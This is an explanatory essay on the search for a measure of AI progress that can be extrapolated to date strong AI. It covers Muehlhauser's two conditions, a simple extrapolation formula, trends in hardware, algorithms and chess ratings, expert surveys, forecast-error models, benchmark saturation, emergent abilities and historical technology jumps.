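# Finding a measure of AI progress that can be extrapolated and that shows when strong AI has arrived

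## What was the search for a measure of AI progress meant to find?

In May 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay on when strong AI would arrive. Strong AI here means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Muehlhauser reviewed surveys of experts and trends in computer hardware and software, and found little in them that would fix a date. He thought it might help to look for a measure of AI progress that grows predictably enough to extrapolate and that, at a given level, "robustly implies the arrival of Strong AI". As far as he knew, nobody had found one, and he doubted that anyone could learn much about the date from trends until somebody did and argued the case well.

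A measure, or metric, is a number that a fixed procedure assigns to AI systems so that people can compare, for example, a system from 2005 with one from 2013. The procedure may simply count how many calculations a computer performs per second for each dollar of its price. It may also use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The measure can then be the share of tasks that a system gets right. If the values follow a steady pattern when plotted against the systems' dates, that pattern is a trend. To extrapolate is to assume that the trend will continue and read off values for future years. The threshold is the level of the measure that is supposed to correspond to strong AI.

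Muehlhauser's first property requires past growth to be regular enough to project forward with a useful range of error. His second requires that once a system reaches the threshold, strong AI has very likely arrived. Excellent chess does not meet this second condition, because a system can play it without being a strong AI, even though a strong AI could presumably play it too. A measure can also meet one condition and fail the other. Computing power per dollar had a long and steady record by 2013 but no agreed threshold, whereas the share of human jobs that machines can do has an obvious threshold near 100% but had no comparable record to extrapolate.

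### What counted as strong AI

Muehlhauser took the term "strong AI" from that month's journalism. Kevin Drum had just predicted in *Mother Jones* that AIs would be as smart as humans by 2040. The essay follows this usage, in which "strong AI" refers to what machines can do.

Philosophers use "strong AI" in a different sense. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gave the name to the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. He argued against it with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. Readers outside take his answers for a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*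 surveys the many critical replies. Whoever is right, Searle's sense is of no use for Muehlhauser's search. Searle held that two systems could pass the same conversational test while only one of them understood anything. If so, no level of performance could imply strong AI as he defined it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, point out that some versions of the Chinese room argument would stand even if an AI behaved exactly like a human, so they restrict their study of AI forecasts to behaviour.

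That still leaves open which behaviour. An operational definition replaces a concept with a check that somebody could carry out, and three months after his essay Muehlhauser set out four of them in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for what the earlier essay called strong AI.) He put them in what looked like rising order of difficulty:

- The Turing test goes back to Alan Turing's proposal of 1950 that a computer which can pass for human in typed conversation should count as intelligent. Muehlhauser used the version behind the $100,000 Loebner Prize, in which a program would have to fool half the judges over 30 minutes of free conversation and also interpret sound and images.
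- In the coffee test, a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee there.
- In the robot college student test, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do, and gets its degree.
- The employment test comes from Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research. AI programs pass if they could completely automate economically important jobs, whether or not employers actually use them that way.

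Muehlhauser leaned toward the employment test. To make it more precise, he suggested a standard list of jobs, each with a vocational exam that machines could take. This provides both a measure, the share of exams passed, and a threshold, passing nearly all of them.

Other forecasters have asked for more than competence. One survey of AI experts, described in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI*, defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The experts expected this far sooner than they expected that all occupations could be fully automated. That is strange, since machines that met the first target would seem able to do every occupation too. The gap comes from the wording of the target and shows how loosely people hold these dates. Another target is transformative AI,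 meaning AI that could transform society. *Timelines to Transformative AI* places its arrival at the point where the capability exists, possibly in a laboratory, and the transformation later, when enough people have adopted it.

The choice among these targets determines which measures could work. Judges' verdicts on conversations could show that a system had passed the Turing test, but they would show little about the employment test, which in Muehlhauser's version includes the driving exam for a commercial licence. A text-only benchmark can't measure performance on that exam. It could work better for a narrower target, such as the one in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, which requires the computer to do the kind of work a remote employee does at a screen as well as a skilled human would. If the target includes "more cheaply", the measure has to include cost. For transformative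 AI, economic growth statistics could confirm that society had changed, but they would lag behind the arrival of the system that changed it.

Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, later showed how much the details of a target can vary with its purpose. He described a machine that can handle 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median person paid to do them, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. Someone interested in the job market, he wrote, might prefer 70% of occupations, 12 months of training and a cost equal to a human's. Someone worried about losing control of AI might choose a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and require the skill of the 90th-percentile worker at any cost. A machine that outdid most lawyers at 5,000 times their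 fees would count toward the first target but not toward the job-market one.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also said in a 2023 interview that the date of human-level AI "depends on the thresholds." He thought a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation might be two or three years off. *The case for AGI by 2030* distinguishes this from a much more demanding target, AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which could arrive at a different date. Fixing the target in advance also makes forecasts easier to check. When Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser wrote his 2015 study, reviewed old long-range forecasts, it found that vague wording can make it impossible to judge whether a forecast came true.

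### From a measure to a date

With a measure and a target in hand, the arithmetic is short. Suppose the measure now stands at *m* and multiplies by *g* each year. After *t* years it will stand at *m* × *g*^*t*. If strong AI corresponds to the level *T*, then it arrives when *m* × *g*^*t* = *T*, and solving for *t* gives the wait in years:

*t* = log(*T*/*m*) / log(*g*)

*T*/*m* is the factor by which the measure still has to grow, and dividing the logarithms converts that factor into a number of years. Any base of logarithm gives the same answer.

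Suppose the best system today scores 10 on a hypothetical measure, the score doubles every year (*g* = 2), and someone has argued that strong AI corresponds to a score of 640. The score has to grow 64-fold, which takes six doublings, so the wait is six years. If the yearly factor were 1.5, the same formula would give a little over ten years.

The predictability condition has to justify both the value of *g* and the assumption that *g* will stay the same until the measure reaches the threshold. The evidence for both is mostly the past record. (Some measures rise by a fixed amount *d* each year instead of by a fixed factor. The wait is then (*T* − *m*)/*d*, and the condition has to justify *d* in the same way.) The implication condition has to justify *T*, and the past record helps much less with that. The points on the graph all come from systems below the threshold, so a straight line through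 them fits a threshold of 640 as well as one of 64,000. An argument for 640 has to be based on what the measure measures and what strong AI would require. In this example, each doubling of *T* delays the predicted date by a year.

Forecasts made since then often have this form. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* tries to date the arrival of an AI that outperforms an AI company's best programmer by a wide margin. It starts from how long people take to do the hardest tasks that AI can do. It then asks what level on that scale such an AI would need, which is a question about *T*, and when AI will reach that level, which is a question about *g*. The revenue of AI companies can also be plotted and extended, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) observes that it is unclear how much revenue would count as AGI. Without a value for *T*, the formula can't give a date, even if revenue grows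 regularly.

### Why extrapolation looked worth having

A good measure of AI progress might have settled a very large disagreement about when strong AI would arrive. Muehlhauser opened with a 2009 conversation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, thought it obvious that people would build an AI able to improve itself beyond human intelligence within one to ten decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. If Yudkowsky was right, people should already be preparing, but if Aaronson was right, they could sensibly work on other problems.

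Muehlhauser's hope for trends came partly from political forecasting. Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a series of small forecasting tournaments in which 284 experts made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. His summary, the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, reports that they "usually lost to simple extrapolation algorithms". *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes these crude algorithms as automatically predicting more of the same, and reports that the average expert did slightly worse. Experts who drew on many kinds of evidence and doubted themselves sometimes beat the algorithms by a small margin, and formal statistical models beat everybody.

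Tetlock has since complained that readers exaggerated this finding. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) says that experts did have trouble beating extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, but that the results never showed experts were no better than chance. Most of the forecasts looked only one, three or five years ahead. In 2022, the same researchers scored some of the project's 25-year forecasts and found that specialists had done better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes in borders.

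A second difference between Tetlock's result and the AI case is that his algorithms projected the same quantity the question was about. A rule that projects inflation answers a question about inflation, with no need to argue that some level of inflation implies something else. The finding therefore lends support to projecting *g* but has no bearing on *T*. Evidence from technology forecasting is closer to the AI case, and it also favors projecting trends. Muehlhauser's 2015 study cites a large review of past technology forecasts, by Mullins, which suggests that quantitative trend analysis has typically been more accurate than expert judgment or any other method. But that review also compared methods on questions that had a usable trend, which forecasters of strong AI lacked.

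The obvious alternative was to ask people who work on AI, but the surveys available in 2013 were poor. One drew on 35 participants at a 2011 conference on human-level machine intelligence, who presumably attended because they took the idea seriously. Five doubted it would ever happen, and the median answer among the other 30 was a 50% chance by 2050. A more representative survey from 1973 had "more than 50 years" as its most common answer, which sets no upper limit. MIRI also cited research on expertise suggesting that experts should be bad at such forecasts, since they get no feedback on predictions about an event that has not yet happened.

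A well-known piece of evidence against the experts rests on a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common, and reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that last result to the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently read a column recording how each person reached a prediction as if it recorded whether the person was an expert. When the predictions are sorted correctly, the groups differ. In Armstrong's recount, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. This makes the choice of whom to ask more worrying, if anything, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into the field and to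 publish a date. AI Impacts, the forecasting project that published Grace's correction, judged AI predictions less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative.

In 2013, Muehlhauser said that nobody should be 70% confident that AI would come within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. Two years later, he gave his 70% range as roughly 10 to 120 years and said he might well give a different one if asked again.

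## Why had nobody made the argument by 2013?

By 2013 forecasters had several trends to work with. Computing had been getting cheaper for a century, algorithms had improved, and chess programs had gone from beginner's level to beating the world champion. A few people had also tried to estimate how much of human ability machines already matched. For different reasons, none of these gave Muehlhauser a measure that he could extrapolate and that would show when strong AI had arrived.

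### Hardware

Hardware had the best record. Figures from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, cited in Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI, show that calculations per second per $1,000 grew exponentially from 1900 to 2010. Growth continued even after 2004, when gains in the speed of single processors slowed and computer makers had to run several side by side.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had based a forecast on this record. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he expected greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He kept those dates when he annotated the essay in 2003, but conceded that people might build computers with enough raw power and still not know how to organise the parts so that they behaved intelligently. He thought this was the strongest argument against his forecast, and summed it up in a half-joking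 law that the effectiveness of software grows at best with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware.

So hardware supplied a growth rate *g* but no threshold *T*. Many forecasters took *T* from estimates of the brain's computing power, but those differed by many orders of magnitude, and a computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program. Armstrong and Sotala found a family of predictions of the type "Moore's law hence AI", where Moore's law is the regular growth in computing power. They separated "grind" (progress that follows from enough money and labour) from insight (new ideas that nobody can schedule). People are fairly good at predicting grind. A forecast from hardware therefore works only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights, and forecasters often skipped that step.

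### Algorithms

If software was the missing part, its progress was the obvious thing to extrapolate, and some of that progress was very fast. Muehlhauser quoted the optimization expert Martin Grötschel, who said that a standard production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. In chess, the program Deep Junior played in 2003 at the level that IBM's Deep Blue had reached in 1997, with a hundredth of the computing speed.

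On average, the planning algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.0 a year and the chess algorithms by a similar factor, about 2.2. Each average comes from only two dates, so it can't show whether the improvement was gradual or sudden. In another of Muehlhauser's examples it was sudden. A single breakthrough, published in 2012, made one method of checking proofs 20 orders of magnitude more efficient. He also noted that examples of very slow progress were easy to find, and that he wasn't sure what a general measure of software progress would look like. Algorithms therefore failed the predictability condition. They also failed the implication condition, because a program that becomes a thousand times faster at solving planning problems can still solve only planning problems.

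Muehlhauser compared forecasting AI to forecasting mathematics. In 1900 David Hilbert published 23 unsolved problems. Mathematicians settled some quickly and others after decades, and many were still open in 2013. In a lecture in the early 1920s, Hilbert reportedly said that everyone present would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He said that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that nobody would see a proof that a certain number involving the square root of 2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proofs came in the opposite order. Kusmin proved the transcendence result a few years later, and Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote, and a proof made with AI settled it in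 November 2026.

The comparison fits AI only if AI depends on a few large insights. Moore's law also rests on many inventions, and Armstrong and Sotala suggest that it stays regular because the efforts of many engineers average out. Progress toward strong AI could have been regular for the same reason. If it instead needed a few large insights, forecasters were worse off than Hilbert, who had exact statements of what remained to be proved.

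### The share of human abilities

Another approach is to measure what share of human abilities machines already match and how fast that share is rising, which doesn't require knowing how progress happens. As with the share of jobs, the threshold is near 100%, so the implication condition looks easy to meet.

Muehlhauser cited the statistician I. J. Good as an early example. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good repeated an earlier argument that people would build an ultra-intelligent machine within a few decades. He also sorted computers into thirteen generations, eight of which had already arrived, but the number of generations depends on where one draws the lines between them.

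The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher until 1993, asked other people for the fraction. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he and a few colleagues with twenty years in the field guessed what fraction of the distance from its starting point to human level the field had covered in that time. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that they said 5 to 10%, without noticeable acceleration. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years, the rest takes 20/*f* − 20 years at the same pace, which is 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%. Hanson concluded that there was probably "at least a century to go".

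He kept asking, and the answers show a flaw in the method. In October 2013 he added three from one workshop. Wendy Hall said that computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way to human level in twenty years, and Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which find values that obey a set of rules, had passed human level twenty years earlier. If the three fields count equally, with Hall's at 1% and Faltings's at 100%, the average is about 40%, and human level is some 30 years away at the same pace. Without constraint satisfaction, the average falls to about 10% and human level is 170 years away. If strong AI needs every field to reach human level, it must wait for the slowest, which by Hall's answer alone would take almost 2,000 years. The answers give no reason to prefer any of these calculations. Measuring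 the share of human ability that AI has reached requires an agreed list of human abilities and of how much each one matters, and nobody had one.

Hanson's result also depended on his choice of respondents. They were people he happened to ask, and Open Philanthropy listed them among the survey samples that nobody had chosen by an objective criterion. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied his arithmetic to his roughly fifteen respondents and to 107 machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016. Counting from 2020, the median wait was 372 years for Hanson's group and 36 years for the larger one. Experience explains part of the gap. Among the 2016 researchers, the median was 24 years for those with less than ten years in their field and 142 years for those with at least twenty, of whom there were only eight. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents thought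 progress was accelerating, but the arithmetic doesn't account for acceleration.

Even an agreed list would have gone out of date. Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. This sensibly kept anyone from redefining a field around whatever had gone well, but it also left out abilities that nobody had yet thought to list. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil 2025) reproduces a table from a 2016 business article on what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, which by 2025 were among the abilities people most associated with AI. Also in 2016, Henry Kautz told Hanson that language processing had come 10% of the way to human level in twenty years, with noticeable acceleration in the last five. At the average rate over those twenty years, the remaining 90% would take another 180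 years.

### Computer chess

Unlike the other software trends, chess had a single scale with a long record. Players have ratings, and a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time, according to a 2018 blog post by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). Programs can earn ratings the same way people do. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) plotted the programs' rise from 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997.

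Anyone could have extrapolated the ratings of chess programs. In Creative Computing (1984), the chess master David Levy put the best programs at just above 1600 in 1974 and around 1850 in 1978. By 1984 one program had a master's rating, which means at least 2200. At that rate of about 60 points a year, programs would gain the remaining 580 points to Bobby Fischer's rating at retirement, 2780, in a little under ten years. Levy drew a graph of this kind in 1986, from ratings between 1967 and 1985, and it pointed to 1994, according to an account of his book in a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). Kurzweil published an extrapolation in 1990 that was almost exactly right. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

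Experts found it much harder. In 1984, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, Levy asked 43 participants when it would happen, and Muehlhauser's essay gives the spread of their answers:

| Answer | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 13 |
| 1997 (correct) | 1 |
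| 1998–2009 | 17 |
| 2010–2056 | 11 |
| Never | 1 |

Levy himself predicted 2014, twenty years later than his graph implied. Robert Hyatt, who wrote chess programs, predicted 2000, but by 1993 he had changed his prediction to between 2010 and 2020. His reason, given in the discussion with Phelps and Whitley, was that programs could not judge when a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop, was worth defending. Defending it sometimes won the game, but sometimes tied up all the program's pieces. Hyatt was right about this weakness, but Deep Blue still beat the world champion in 1997.

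The survey is weaker evidence than it looks for Muehlhauser's conclusion that extrapolation beats expert opinion. The median answer was about 2000, three years too late, and Levy's graph was three years too early. As a group, the participants did about as well as his trend line, although most of them individually did worse. The correct date is also less certain than it seems, because Levy (1997) reviewed the match and concluded only that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, not necessarily the strongest.

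Still, the trend was regular, for a fairly simple reason. Chess programs look ahead by trying out sequences of moves, and each additional ply, a move by one side, multiplies the number of sequences to examine. Richard Title, another participant in the 1993 discussion, cited studies in which one more ply added about 200 rating points. Moravec estimated that the number of sequences machines could explore grew ten-millionfold over the forty years, while ratings rose by about 1,900 points. At 200 points a ply, that is nine or ten plies, each requiring about five and a half times as much searching as the one before. This assumes that search produced the whole gain, though Moravec also mentions a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. So when computing power multiplies by a steady factor each year, the rating should rise by a steady number of points.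 Vinge's half-joking law describes this pattern, as does the Princeton post, which reports a "remarkably linear" rise in ratings over more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. The need to multiply computing power for each fixed gain in rating didn't keep computers from the championship, because the champion was only a few hundred points ahead.

Chess therefore met the predictability condition about as well as anything in software has. Some people also thought it met the implication condition. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* notes that they had long seen chess as a sign of general intelligence, and in 1976 Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In 1989 two programs, Hitech and Deep Thought,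 each beat a respected grandmaster. By 2013, when Muehlhauser wrote, chess programs were far better than any human player but could still only play chess.

Muehlhauser asked how obvious Good's mistake would have been in 1976. It was probably not obvious at all. Good assumed that whatever made a machine as strong as a grandmaster at chess would also make it strong at other things. The best programs of the time were hundreds of rating points below a grandmaster, and the only grandmasters anyone could study were people, who could also hold a conversation and learn a trade. Machines later reached that strength mostly through search, which works in chess because the rules are few and exact and a program can check the consequences of a move for itself. Good couldn't have learned this from the ratings, which measured only how well the programs played.

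Moravec tried to generalize from the result. On his scale for comparing computers with brains, Deep Blue had about 3% of a human brain's processing power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency. He expected machines to match people at more common skills as general-purpose computers became more powerful than Deep Blue. But this uses chess only as a single data point for a hardware forecast, and the forecast has the same gap as Vinge's.

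### Was narrow AI the obstacle?

Much of this is because AI before 2013 was narrow, with each system doing one kind of task. Deep Blue, for example, played chess but couldn't solve Grötschel's planning problem, which needed different software. As a result, no measure of general ability had a history to extrapolate.

Researchers had noticed part of the problem long before 2013. Schaeffer (1991) outlined a conference panel on computer chess at which David Wilkins was to describe a new kind of games tournament. Its rules would reward programs that learned and stop people from hand-tailoring the formula a program uses to evaluate positions. Without such rules, a rising score partly reflects how much the programmers know about the game, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to the next task.

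A general test would not have helped much at that stage either. Every system of 2000 or 2010 would have scored close to zero on a broad set of human tasks, and near-zero scores show no trend to extrapolate. Erdil argues that extrapolation works best for tasks AI can already do with some minimal competence and is a poor guide to tasks it can't do at all. In 2013, most of the tasks people did for a living were ones AI couldn't do at all.

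But narrowness can't be the whole explanation, because a measure can describe a field instead of a single system. Nilsson's employment test measures what AI programs can do between them, so a collection of narrow programs could have taken the same vocational exams every year, and the share they passed would have been a rough record of progress. Nobody seems to have kept one, and Muehlhauser suggested the exams only after he wrote his essay on dates. Part of the reason may be that few people had tried. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised at how many forecasters neither broke the problem into parts nor built a model they could check against data, and some forecasters relied openly on their feelings.

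The explanation fits hardware worst. Computing power is as general as a measure could be, because any program can use it, and its record went back to 1900. It failed as a measure because nobody could say how much of it strong AI would need, or show that the software would follow. Even if forecasters had had a broad system with a long run of test scores, they would still have had to justify *T*. Later systems have passed one broad test after another without settling whether strong AI had arrived.

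## When is a trend in AI regular enough to extrapolate?

AI systems can now take the same broad tests year after year, which gives forecasters records they lacked in 2013. But no real measure grows by exactly the same factor every year, so the predictability condition needs a standard for how much variation is too much, and research on the prices of other technologies provides one.

### A trend with random shocks

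*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the price of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the price changes by a constant μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation *s*. The shocks accumulate because each year's change starts from the previous year's price.

A forecaster who has seen *n* yearly changes takes their average as an estimate of μ and projects it *k* years ahead. New shocks will push the outcome away from the forecast, and *k* of them add a variance of *s*²*k*. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *s*²/*n*. The forecast repeats that same mistake every year for *k* years, which adds *s*²*k*²/*n*. Together:

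error variance = *s*²(*k* + *k*²/*n*)

The forecaster has to estimate *s* from the same few changes, which multiplies the variance by (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3). This factor is close to 1 for a long record, but with three changes or fewer the formula gives no usable answer.

The hypothetical measure from the first section stands at 10, doubles every year on average and has a threshold of 640, six doublings away. If there are nine yearly values, so *n* = 8, and growth in a typical year differs from one doubling by half a doubling, so *s* = 0.5, then the error variance six years ahead is 0.25 × (6 + 36/8), or about 2.6. The factor of 7/5 for a short record raises it to 3.7, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 doublings. The central forecast for the sixth year is 640, but the true value should fall between 170 and 2,400 about 70% of the time. The measure should reach 640 between four and a half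 and eight and a half years from now.

That is roughly as regular as transistor prices, whose logarithm fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with shocks of 0.24. For solar panels, the average fall was 0.10 and the shocks were 0.15. If the hypothetical measure were as erratic relative to its growth rate as solar panel prices (*s* = 1.5), its 70% range in the sixth year would run from 12 to 34,000, so it could have hardly moved or reached fifty times the threshold.

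Dividing the standard error by the expected growth, μ*k*, shows what regularity depends on:

relative error = (*s*/μ) × √(1/*k* + 1/*n*)

The ratio *s*/μ compares the noise with the growth. The 1/*k* term shrinks over a longer forecast because the new shocks partly average out, but the error never falls below (*s*/μ)/√*n*. Only a longer record can lower that limit.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the six years of prices before each date. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been, probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to be similar. Doubling the variance in the example widens the range of dates to between four and ten years. For solar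 panels, the corrected model gave a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013, while the plain formula would have given about 1%.

This is good evidence that trends in technology can be worth projecting, though the test was somewhat biased in their favor. Farmer and Lafond arrived at the 53 technologies by dropping 13, including nuclear electricity, that had not clearly improved over their whole records. Someone making forecasts at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

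Plotting the trend against a different variable isn't much of a check either. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product had ever been made. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. So agreement between a projection of AI scores against dates and one against computing power may be weaker evidence than it seems that either is right.

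### Scores with a ceiling

Prices can keep falling by 10% a year for decades, but a test score can't go above 100%. Test scores therefore tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

The usual way to straighten such a curve is to convert each score *p* into log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If the log odds rise by 1 every year from −3, the scores run 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. Someone who saw only the first three scores would see them more than double each year and expect them to pass 100% two years later. Someone who saw 27%, 50% and 73% would expect 96% the next year instead of 88%. Someone who started watching at 88% would conclude that progress was stalling, even though the log odds were still rising by 1 a year.

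Log odds help only if the real ceiling is 100%. If some of the questions have wrong answer keys, the curve flattens before reaching it. The larger problem is that the record is short. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. Two years give only two yearly changes, which is fewer than the error formula needs. Testing every month would give a better estimate of the noise but not of the drift, since the average change depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them.

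### Abilities that appear suddenly

On some tests, the scores of AI systems seemed to have no trend until they jumped. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Language models learn to predict text, and the number of calculations used in this training is called training compute. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² calculations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped in the same way at about five times that amount.

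The flat stretch before a jump could mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meaning called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance.

In 2023 three computer scientists at Stanford, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and that the scorer gives credit only if all *L* digits are right. If the digits are independent, the model scores about *p*^*L*. For an answer of five digits, this gives:

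| Chance of getting each digit right | Score when all five must be right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column appears to stay at zero and then jump. This is especially true on a test with only a hundred questions, where a true score of 0.03% will almost always show up as zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Many of the original examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities people had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and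 the other giving all or nothing on multiple-choice questions.

Wei and colleagues had already suspected something like this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models got larger, they assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not let them predict the size at which scores would start to rise, and they thought strict scoring was at best part of the explanation.

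Later work has mostly supported that more cautious view. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two large multiple-choice exams, one of them in Chinese. Scores stayed flat until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then improved. The same pattern appeared under the Brier score, a smooth measure of error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error, so some apparent effects of model size may be luck. Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but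 not all of them.

For a forecaster, the cause of a jump matters less than whether anyone can predict when it will happen. In addition, the formula *p*^*L* converts the accuracy on each digit, which is the smooth measure, into the chance of getting the whole sum right, which is the strict one. Nobody has such a formula for writing a program that works or doing a job acceptably, and people usually care most about these all-or-nothing results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump, when they know where to look.

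Barez and colleagues describe a method by Snell and others for predicting whether an ability will have appeared in models with up to four times as much compute. The method gives small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The prediction is based on how this shift depends on the amount of extra training. This is useful, but its range is fairly short, since the step from GPT-3 to PaLM took two years and was twice as large.

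### Technologies that jump

Technologies other than language models have also changed suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years' progress in five, which counted as a jump of 95 years.

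AI Impacts investigated 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of them had at least one jump of ten years' progress or more. There were 88 such jumps, from 63 events, but many occurred in records too irregular to establish the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a jump of at least a century's progress that was also clearly outside the earlier trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained such a jump. AI Impacts had picked trends in which jumps seemed likely, so it treats these frequencies as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

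They are still high enough to worry about. Under Farmer and Lafond's model, a jump of a century should practically never happen, and they found little sign of extreme shocks in their data. But they mostly used the prices of established products, while AI Impacts mostly used records, which a single unusual machine can break, and the best score of any AI system is also a record.

Some of the jumps had a cause that an observer could have noticed beforehand. Passenger ships had been crossing the Atlantic a little faster each decade until 1919, when the first non-stop flight made the crossing about four times as fast as the best liner (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Aeroplanes had been improving gradually, but they could not set a record until they had the range to cross the ocean, and by then they were much faster than ships. Grace thinks an observer who had followed the speed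 of rockets could likewise have foreseen the jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957. There was much less evidence from which to foresee the jump that came with nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

AI could produce a jump like the aeroplane's if a system must reach some minimum level of reliability before it can do a job at all. Its other abilities could improve for years without affecting a count of jobs done, and then all affect it at once when the system becomes reliable enough.

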